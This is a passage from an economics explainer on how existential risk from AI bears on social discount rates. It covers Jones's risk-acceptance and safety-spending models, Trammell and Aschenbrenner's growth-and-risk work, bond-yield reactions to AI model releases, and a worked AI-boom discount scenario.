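with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a risk of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. As in Ord's general version, the size of the population and the discount rate cancel.

How soon society reaches that point depends on η. If η is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, so society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If η is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

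Jones chose the 1% yearly risk for illustration. If the risk is 2% instead, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. For Americans it is already worth six, so they shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever of the three values η takes.

Rich and poor people may therefore disagree about AI even if they agree about its dangers. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to an American who consumes half the average, and she would accept the 2% gamble. It is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the average, and he would reject even the 1% gamble. As the poorer person gets richer, she becomes less willing to take these gambles, though she is no more patient than before.

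In his second model, Jones considers a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, including when AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
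|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With an η of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would add little to welfare, which has an upper limit that Americans are already fairly close to. Welfare has no limit if η is 1 or less, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, so he prefers values above 1.

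Longer lives raise the extinction risk a planner would accept, because they don't have diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Because the model's effective discount rate includes deaths, it also falls, from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A planner would then accept a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

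Discounting less can therefore make the planner either more or less cautious. With an η of 2 and infinite consumption, when Jones lowers the effective rate from 2% to 0.55%, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the effective rate falls to 0.05%. AI then makes the future worth about eleven times as much, so the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

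Such a high figure depends partly on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50% with no discounting. Even this case treats a world with twice as many people alive as twice as good, which not everyone accepts.

Jones notes that he also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Some people alive today would die waiting for the new medicine, so whether to wait depends partly on how much weight the planner gives them.

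Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of futures, from abundance under AI that serves human interests to immediate or delayed extinction after a misaligned system takes control. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might refuse to develop AI if some risk always remained. As in Jones's model, the planner could accept that remaining risk only if welfare had no upper limit, and even then would pay a great deal for safety.

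### How much to spend on prevention

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that price, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to about $5,000 a year, or 6% of output.

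A comparison with Covid-19 prompted the paper. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but it shows that a rich society will accept large economic losses when a danger threatens its own members. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI much higher than 0.3%.

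The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. He assumes that spending cannot remove half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the rest. He sets η at 2, discounts at about 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. With these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

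| Change to the main case | Share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive now, also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of risk, effectiveness, timing and value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount would fall to zero if the money were five times less effective.

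The value Jones places on preventing extinction is much better supported than his assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk. Agencies already use the $10 million figure for road safety and pollution, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce AI risk. His results make a strong case for spending enough to measure that effect, but a weaker case for spending 15.8% of output.

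The discount rate has little effect here because the danger is near and the calculation leaves out later generations, whose weight depends much more on the rate. With the value of a life held at $10 million, solving his equation gives spending of about 17% of output at a discount rate of zero, 14% at 3% and 12% at 5%. Varying the rate across this range changes the result less than varying the assumption about how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

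Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to argue for prevention, and their argument also doesn't depend on giving weight to future generations. At a value of $10 million per life, for example, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to the whole country.

This approach also limits what a government can ask of its citizens, since it should stop when a further reduction in risk costs more than $10 million for each life it can expect to save. A government that also gave full weight to everyone who might ever live could demand far larger sacrifices. But when each country counts only its own citizens' lives, it ignores the benefits of its spending to everyone else, so total spending will probably be too low even if every government calculates correctly.

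Actual spending is much lower. Ord estimated that as of 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this figure greatly understates the true effort because it excludes the cost of regulations and of programmes that also prevent smaller disasters. They add that 300 years ago people hardly had a concept of causing their own extinction, so any spending is an increase. That increase may be due as much to nuclear weapons and better science as to wealth.

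### Whether wealth eventually makes the world safer

A richer society may pay more for safety but still face greater danger if the same growth brings more powerful technology. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has also written about the future of AI, studied which effect is larger. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* explains their basic idea. A poor society spends almost everything on consumption, so risk rises as its economy grows. Once people are rich enough, they move resources into safety, and risk begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that worsens and then improves as countries develop.

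In the 2024 model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. Society actually consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or watching for new diseases. The yearly risk of extinction is

h = constant × A^α × x^β

where α shows how fast technology raises the risk and β how well sacrifices reduce it. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption unchanged instead, x halves and the risk falls by half.

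At first, people in the model give up no consumption for safety, because each unit of it matters a lot to them and they don't yet value the future much. The risk therefore rises with technology. Eventually the last unit of consumption does less good than the safety it could buy, and from then on they give up a growing share of their consumption.

Whether humanity survives in the long run depends on η. If η is above 1, the risk eventually falls fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite. If η is exactly 1, the risk still falls, but so slowly that eventual extinction is certain. If η is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. A high η helps because extra consumption soon adds little to people's lives, while staying alive remains valuable.

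Even when the risk falls, it falls slowly. With technology growing at 2% a year and an η of 1.5, the risk eventually declines by 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year, so most of the potential growth goes into safety. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at Stern's 0.1% a year and find a 65% chance that humanity survives indefinitely. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose several of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

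If this decline happens, it would resolve Thorstad's worry about a danger that never passes. It would also make the idea that growth lowers the discount rate nearly right. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a permanent rise in the level of technology affects safety policy much as a proportional fall in the planner's discount rate would. A wealthy but impatient society might therefore protect itself about as well as a poorer and more patient one, even though growth had not lowered its δ.

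The same argument doesn't apply to a recoverable collapse that destroys a fixed share of everyone's consumption. Growth makes survival more valuable compared with consumption, but in standard models of such collapses, as they point out, rich and poor people will give up the same share of income to avoid losing, say, a tenth of their consumption.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk, even if it raises the risk for a while, because society reaches a safe future sooner. In the simulation, a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

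The argument depends on where the danger comes from. Some comes from existing technology, such as nuclear missiles, which could cause a catastrophe in any year that people keep them. Faster growth reduces this danger by shortening the wait for better protection. If growth stopped, the danger would remain forever, and extinction would eventually become certain.

Other dangers come from developing something new. Faster growth raises the total risk from a series of experiments if rushing makes each one more dangerous, but doesn't change the total if each experiment carries the same risk at any speed.

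In the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine these dangers and look for the growth rate that minimises total risk. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

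For example, suppose reaching a safer level of technology at today's pace involves a 4% risk from existing technology and a 1% risk from new experiments. Doubling the pace halves the time people are exposed to the existing technology, which cuts that risk to 2%. If the yearly risk from experiments rises with the square of the pace, the total risk from experiments doubles to 2%.

| Pace of development | Existing technology | New experiments | Total risk |
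|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Today's | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Twice today's | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Four times today's | 1% | 4% | 5% |

If the two starting risks were swapped, half of today's pace would be safest. The safest pace can therefore be above zero and still be slower than today's. The result is of little use for judging AI until someone estimates how much of its danger comes from developing new systems and how much from leaving existing ones in use.

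Jones reached a different conclusion in a 2016 model, where it may be best for a rich society to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. In that model, danger comes only from new discoveries, so a society that stops making them is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against stopping because some dangers already exist.

Their argument also concerns progress in general, so it doesn't show that developing AI faster is safer if research on controlling it stays at the same pace. In one of their examples, the tools that protect people improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology. Speeding up other technology can then make extinction certain where survival had been possible. They also warn against using their results to oppose regulation, because growth makes people safer in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

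### Rivalry, technology and the limits of money

The model has a single planner who weighs safety against consumption for everyone, but real governments and companies compete with one another. Growiec and Prettner argue that firms may have to hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so will cut costs and take their customers. They think the pressure is probably strongest in the armed forces. A government that fears conquest may build a dangerous weapon however rich its people are.

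Greater wealth can help when the only obstacle to a safety measure is that nobody wants to pay for it. Suppose a measure costs 20 and is worth 10 to each of ten countries. It is worth 100 to them together, but no country will pay for it alone. If they all become richer and the measure becomes worth 30 to each, any one of them has a reason to pay the full cost.

Fear of conquest is harder to overcome because a richer country also has more to lose by falling behind, so growth may raise its spending on weapons as well as on safety. Growth also makes an arms agreement more valuable to both sides, but each still needs a way to check that the other is keeping it. Competition between companies is easier to deal with because a government can impose the same rules on every firm in its territory.

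Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, but argue that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if the policy failure were serious and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of becoming rich sooner. That is true within the model, but an arms race over AI might be such a failure, and it would need to last only until the catastrophe happened.

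According to Harris, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument that the danger will pass, but objected to its assumption that consumption creates the risk. The worst dangers plausibly come from new technology, and consuming less would not make an engineered virus any less deadly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model answers this criticism, because technology now raises the risk directly. They interpret lower consumption broadly, to include the benefits people give up when they ban a dangerous process or pay for monitoring. The newer model improves on the earlier version, but it still assumes that these sacrifices reduce the risk faster than technology raises it.

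If β were no greater than α, humanity could avoid extinction only by letting its consumption fall to zero. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* objected that survival in the 2020 draft depended heavily on such assumptions, even if people cooperated perfectly and gave the future full weight, and that there was little evidence for them. There is little evidence about the values of α and β either. Nobody knows whether each doubling of spending on AI safety would halve the risk or barely change it.

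Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect the worse case. Engineers usually make machines safer by studying their failures, but people might not survive the first failure of an AI system powerful enough to take control. More money can pay for more research beforehand, but it can't replace what engineers would learn from a failure.

A society that can't make a technology safe can still decline to use it, as society does in Jones's first model when it stops using AI. Declining becomes more attractive as a society gets richer, because it has less need for the extra consumption the technology would provide. But this works only if everyone else who could build the technology also declines.

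## How expectations about AI move long-term interest rates

People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them have less reason to save for the years after it arrives. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that either belief should raise long-term real interest rates today. If so, bond prices reflect investors' expectations about AI, and a government that takes its discount rate from the bond market unintentionally adopts those expectations.

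### Why riches and extinction should both raise rates

A woman of 40 who expects to earn ten times her present salary from 2040 has little reason to save for retirement. She would rather borrow against that income and spend more now. If millions of people do the same, interest rates have to rise until others are willing to lend. In the Ramsey rule, her expectation raises the growth term, ηg. Someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by 2040 also has little reason to save, and that expectation raises the hazard term, h.

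Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it lifts growth in world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They show that the argument holds in three families of economic models: those with one representative household, those in which people can't insure against every risk, and those with overlapping generations.

How much interest rates should rise depends on how likely investors think extinction or extreme abundance is. A bond that matures after extinction is worth nothing, and one that matures after extreme abundance is worth almost nothing because its owner no longer needs the money. If investors think there is a probability p that either will happen before a bond matures in t years, they will pay about a fraction p less for it, which raises its annual yield by −ln(1 − p)/t.

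| Chance of extinction or extreme abundance before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. The table supports their argument against near-certainty that AI will transform the world within a decade. It gives much less support against a moderate view, because a one-in-ten chance within 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points to the rate. An economist could detect that in a real rate of 2% only by knowing what the rate would be without any expectations about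 AI.

### Whether expected growth raises rates in practice

The argument also assumes that expected growth raises interest rates, but over seven centuries the two have tended to move in opposite directions. Chow and colleagues reply that the relationship depends on the time horizon. A central bank that sets rates too high slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates go with low growth in the short run. Over decades that effect fades, and they expect growth to drive rates.

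Chow and colleagues first look at inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields show the real rate without any guess about future prices. They used bonds from Britain (since 1985), Canada (since 1991), Australia (since 1995) and the United States (since 1999), and compared 10-, 15- and 20-year yields with economic growth over the same periods. Higher real rates came before faster growth. But even the British record, the longest, contains fewer than two separate 20-year periods, and they call this part of their evidence only suggestive.

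Chow and colleagues' other evidence covers far more countries, 89 in all. To get real rates, they subtracted long-term inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, using some 30 years of forecasts that professional forecasters gave the firm Consensus Economics. They report a clear positive link between real rates and forecasters' growth expectations, and between real rates and bursts of valuable patents, which give investors a reason to expect growth. Andrews and Farboodi, two economists who have studied how bonds react to AI news, say the paper's June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries.

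All of this evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, and growth of 30% a year might affect interest rates differently. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects only more of what she already buys has little use for extra money later. If she expects AI to bring a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to her life, she may want to save as much as she can to afford it. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where rates can stay flat or fall as growth speeds up in models with a growing variety of goods.

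### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the theory on the dates of major AI model releases. The version of 8 July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, with releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell, whereas they should have risen if the releases had led investors to expect more growth or a greater risk of extinction.

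Yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around AI model releases, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries also fell. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because of leaks, since some laboratories had given outside testers early access.

Next, Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether they were good news about the pace of AI. They used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, and checked whether the forecast date for the first general AI system moved closer around each release. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. The table shows the probability of seeing bond movements at least as large if the releases had no effect, based on 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates and corrected for the number of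 bonds tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields therefore fell mainly when AI seemed to be arriving sooner. The result holds when any single release is excluded, but it becomes statistically insignificant when certain sets of two or three are excluded. A stricter test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, gives weaker results over the longer window.

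The overlap between release windows is a bigger problem. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, and each window covers 30 trading days on either side of a release, so every trading day that year lies within at least one window. Andrews and Farboodi separate the overlapping effects by assuming that each release moves yields in the same way and that the effects are additive. They admit that this solution is imperfect.

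Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of the laboratories use, mostly moved no differently around releases than at other times. Investors may still have been changing their minds about AI. Chow and colleagues had already warned that theory makes no clear prediction for shares, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used a much narrower window of three days. They estimated the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, leaving out the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds. All four of their estimates rose by about one percentage point between 2020 or 2021 and 2025. In the windows around 26 AI releases, however, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, about a hundredth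 of a point per release. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because they took their list of releases from Andrews and Farboodi. Their result also doesn't show that AI has failed to raise rates, because investors learn about AI on other days, for example when a company announces a new data centre.

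American officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

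### How the reading changed

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), appeared in July 2025. In the next version, later that year, Andrews and Farboodi covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and found the same fall in yields. They took this as a sign that investors had come to expect less growth, or had become less worried or hopeful about extreme outcomes. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No".

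In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show what investors expect it to do. Yields fell most when the news about AI was good, which is hard to explain if investors were simply disappointed.

Yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this is because the releases weren't really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 still rose by 0.5 percentage points around the average "disappointing" release, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

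### Less growth, fewer extremes or more caution

Andrews and Farboodi studied forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. They found that inflation-linked forward rates for years 11 to 20 fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average AI model release, compared with other times. In the simplest model, where one household stands for the whole economy, the Ramsey rule with an η of 2 implies that either expected annual growth could have fallen by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance could have fallen by 0.098 points.

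Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. Both totals are hard to believe. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high or kept rising again for other reasons. A chance that high would have added almost three points to distant real rates, when the ten-year rate was only about 1.5%. Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible.

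They also checked the explanation by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries. Extinction or limitless abundance would make both equally worthless. If only the chance of these outcomes had changed, an ordinary and an inflation-linked bond maturing on the same day would have gained the same percentage. But long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained more, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

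Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, through the precautionary term. If new models had made investors less sure about permanent growth, that term would have lowered the most distant rates most. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates for years 11 to 20 fell by about the same amount, which suggests that uncertainty played little part.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* gives precautionary saving a bigger role. It attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds. PIMCO is a large bond manager with an interest in telling clients that AI is good for bonds, although it used a model built by Federal Reserve staff. The term premium can't be the whole explanation, because Christensen and Rudebusch removed it from their estimates and still found a small decline.

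### Better public finances

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fell because faster growth would make the American government a safer borrower. Tax revenue rises with incomes, but much government spending doesn't. They cite official estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending, such as pensions.

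They calculated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, now worth about $32 trillion, and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. They studied 17 AI releases and found that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.066 points over three days and 0.09 points over fifteen. Their figures imply that investors would have had to raise growth forecasts by only about 0.01 points per release to cause falls of that size.

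The calculation depends heavily on government surpluses after 2055. Expected deficits over the next 30 years have a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the debt has value only because investors expect those later surpluses. Kung and colleagues chose the size of the surpluses to match today's bond prices. They also warn that Congress might spend the gains from growth on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

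Other prices provide little support for this explanation. A government in trouble can default or let inflation reduce its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against an American default over five years did not clearly change around releases, although five-year yields fell. Less fear of inflation would lower yields on ordinary Treasuries, but yields also fell on inflation-linked Treasuries, which already protect their owners against inflation. Public finances may therefore explain why ordinary Treasuries gained more at long maturities, but they probably don't explain the fall in real yields.

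### Who will own the AI

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models in which the effect on interest rates depends on who receives the income from AI, and the two models have opposite results.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI will take over work people now do for wages. The income from that work then goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

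Interest rates can rise despite all this saving, even though the added capital lowers the rent that capital earns. Suppose a machine earns 3% a year in rent, and owning it also improves a household's claim on future AI income by an amount worth another 9% a year. Nobody would sell the machine to make a loan at 3%, so a borrower would have to offer about 12%. Using published forecasts of when AI will arrive, Maresca finds that one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% when each household's share of AI income is proportional to its wealth. Without the competition for shares of that income, they would be about 3%.

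That result depends on the rule for dividing the income. If governments taxed AI profits and shared them equally, extra wealth would not bring a larger share, so there would be no race to accumulate it. If new companies took most of the gains, owning capital today might not bring a share either. In a post about the model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, Maresca says he set out to study the race on its own and makes no strong claims about whether it leaves people better off.

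In his later model, bondholders lose out. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who own shares collect the gains from AI, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may lose income. For example, an accountant with no shares may learn from the release of an impressive new AI model that her job is in danger. She then puts more money into government bonds and accepts a lower return, even though the economy is about to grow faster.

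Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which bondholders don't necessarily lose. In his model, gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of them, and these savings push down interest rates. Both his model and Maresca's second one fit the fall in yields after good news better than the single-household model does. Neither has been tested against data on who bought the bonds.

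The effect on yields may depend on the kind of AI model released. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), Daniel Björkegren compared releases of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, with releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. When they added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell on good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

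That difference would make sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate income among a few owners and open models to spread it more widely, or if open models increase competition and so speed up growth. The small number of releases makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Björkegren's study built on the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's work.

### From bond yields to a social discount rate

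None of these explanations requires anyone to become more patient. If yields fall because accountants fear for their jobs, or because the Treasury looks like a safer borrower, δ stays the same. The fall in yields around AI releases is therefore no reason for a government to give more weight to the welfare of later generations.

Treasuries also cover too short a period to show how investors discount the far future. The longest mature in thirty years, and owners can sell at any time, so they need to consider only what the next buyer will pay.

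Bond prices leave out almost everything that makes extinction bad. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, people's welfare after bonds stop mattering has no effect on prices. An investor who thinks extinction would destroy a million years of good lives will pay the same for a bond as one who cares only about his own death, provided they agree on the odds. They would also pay the same if they expected paradise instead, since a bond is no use there either. A rise in yields caused by AI could therefore reflect expectations of either extinction or paradise.

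Fear of a survivable disaster can cancel out the effect of fear of extinction on interest rates. Suppose investors see a 15% chance of extinction within ten years, a 1% chance of a collapse that cuts consumption to a quarter of today's level, and an 84% chance that nothing changes. With an η of 2, an extra pound is worth sixteen times as much after the collapse as it is today. If the government still pays its debts after the collapse, a ten-year bond has an expected worth of 0.84 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.01 × 16 = 1, so its price is the same as if investors saw no danger.

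Even if a change in yields correctly measured the risk of extinction, a government should not use it to discount the benefits of AI safety, because the discount rate should exclude any risk that the policy itself affects. If officials used the market rate, preventing the catastrophe would look less worthwhile because investors thought the catastrophe was more likely.

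## What AI-driven abundance would do to the rate

A worked scenario can show how an AI boom would change each part of the discount rate, unlike a bond yield, which combines the effects of expected growth, fear and demand for safe assets. Suppose that η is 1.5 and that AI raises growth in consumption per person to 20% a year for ten years, after which growth returns to 2%.

That is a fast boom, but some published forecasts are faster. Growiec and Prettner think that once machines can do all essential work, growth could approach 20% to 30% a year, the pace at which computing power has accumulated. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) puts even odds on measured growth never exceeding ten times its current rate. At the low end, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a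 percentage point to growth by 2030.

| Part of the rate | Before the boom | During the ten years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hazard rate, h | 0.1% | perhaps 0.9% | 0.1%, if the danger passes |
| Growth term, ηg | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Deduction for uncertainty | small | several points, unless the boom is certain | depends on how much doubt about growth remains |

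The boom probably would not change δ, since there is little evidence that sudden wealth makes adults more patient. Even if δ fell to zero, the half-point drop would be negligible next to a growth term of 30%. But it would matter a great deal for lives, because 1,000 units of welfare lost in 200 years would count as 819 instead of 301.

The figure for h comes from Metaculus forecasts. According to Growiec and Prettner, forecasters there in February 2025 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with AI responsible for about 8 percentage points. If all 8 points fell within the ten-year boom, they would add about 0.8% a year to h during the boom, and welfare in every later year would count for 8% less. If the extra risk were permanent, the future as a whole would lose more than half its value, so the duration of the extra risk matters more than its peak.

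### What the boom does to different losses

With growth compounding continuously, people consume 7.4 times as much after ten years as they do today, instead of 1.2 times. An extra unit of consumption then does about a fifteenth as much good as it would have done without the boom. (If growth compounds once a year, it does about an eleventh.)

This reduction happens once. The yearly rate returns to its old level when the boom ends, but people stay rich, so the same fifteenfold cut applies to every later unit. For a loss 100 years away, the cut is equivalent to adding 2.7 percentage points to the rate in every year, and for a loss 500 years away, about half a point.

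The table compares three permanent losses that begin in year 20. It assumes a constant population, keeps h at 0.1% and uses Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With an η of 1.5, a year's welfare is then 8 − 2/√c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

| Permanent loss from year 20 | Present value without the boom | Present value with the boom |
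|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount each year, equal to 10% of today's consumption | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 10% of each year's income | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Extinction | 1,092 | 1,146 |

The values are in years of today's consumption per person. The boom reduces the importance of the fixed loss by a factor of fifteen. It reduces the importance of an AI disaster that destroys a tenth of everyone's income by a factor of only about two and a half, because a tenth of a much larger income is more to lose. Extinction becomes 5% worse, since the people who die would have had slightly better lives. As a result, extinction goes from being about 220 times as bad as the income loss to about 570 times as bad.

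A setback that left everyone alive but permanently cancelled the boom would cause a loss of about 54 on the same scale, a twentieth of the loss from extinction. It would do far more damage than the disaster that takes 10% of income, so a planner shouldn't treat all survivable disasters as small.

The discount also depends on when the disaster happens. Two years into the boom, an extra unit of consumption is worth only about two-fifths less than it would be without the boom. If AI causes an economic disaster early on, its victims will not yet be rich, so there will be little reason to discount their losses.

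### A boom that may not happen

The calculation so far assumes that the boom is certain. If its probability is one half, the discount rate over the ten years rises by less than half of the 13.5 percentage points that a planner would get by using the average growth rate of 11%.

An extra unit is worth almost nothing if the boom comes and its usual amount if it doesn't, so its expected worth is a little more than half of what it would be with no chance of a boom.

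| Chance of the boom | Rise in the ten-year rate, using average growth | Deduction for uncertainty | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 13.5 points | 7.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 24.3 points | 6.0 points | 18.3 points |
| 100% | 27 points | none | 27 points |

If AI-driven abundance and ordinary growth are equally likely, the annual discount rate for a loss 100 years away is only about 0.6 percentage points higher than under ordinary growth alone. The possibility of ordinary growth preserves most of the value of distant consumption, for the same reason that Weitzman's rate falls towards its lowest possible value.

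Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach a similar result with a fuller model. They infer the size of AI-driven productivity jumps from the investment plans of five large technology firms, and use share prices to estimate a roughly 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point. With an η of 1, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add five points. Investors in the model also demand about three points more for holding shares, because share prices depend on whether the jumps occur.

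The estimates assume that the firms are investing sensibly. If the firms have misjudged AI, the expected growth is too high, and the calculation is a poor guide to the right rate. But whatever the exact figures, when much of the expected growth comes from a boom that might not happen, using the average growth rate makes the discount rate too high.

### Goods that AI cannot multiply

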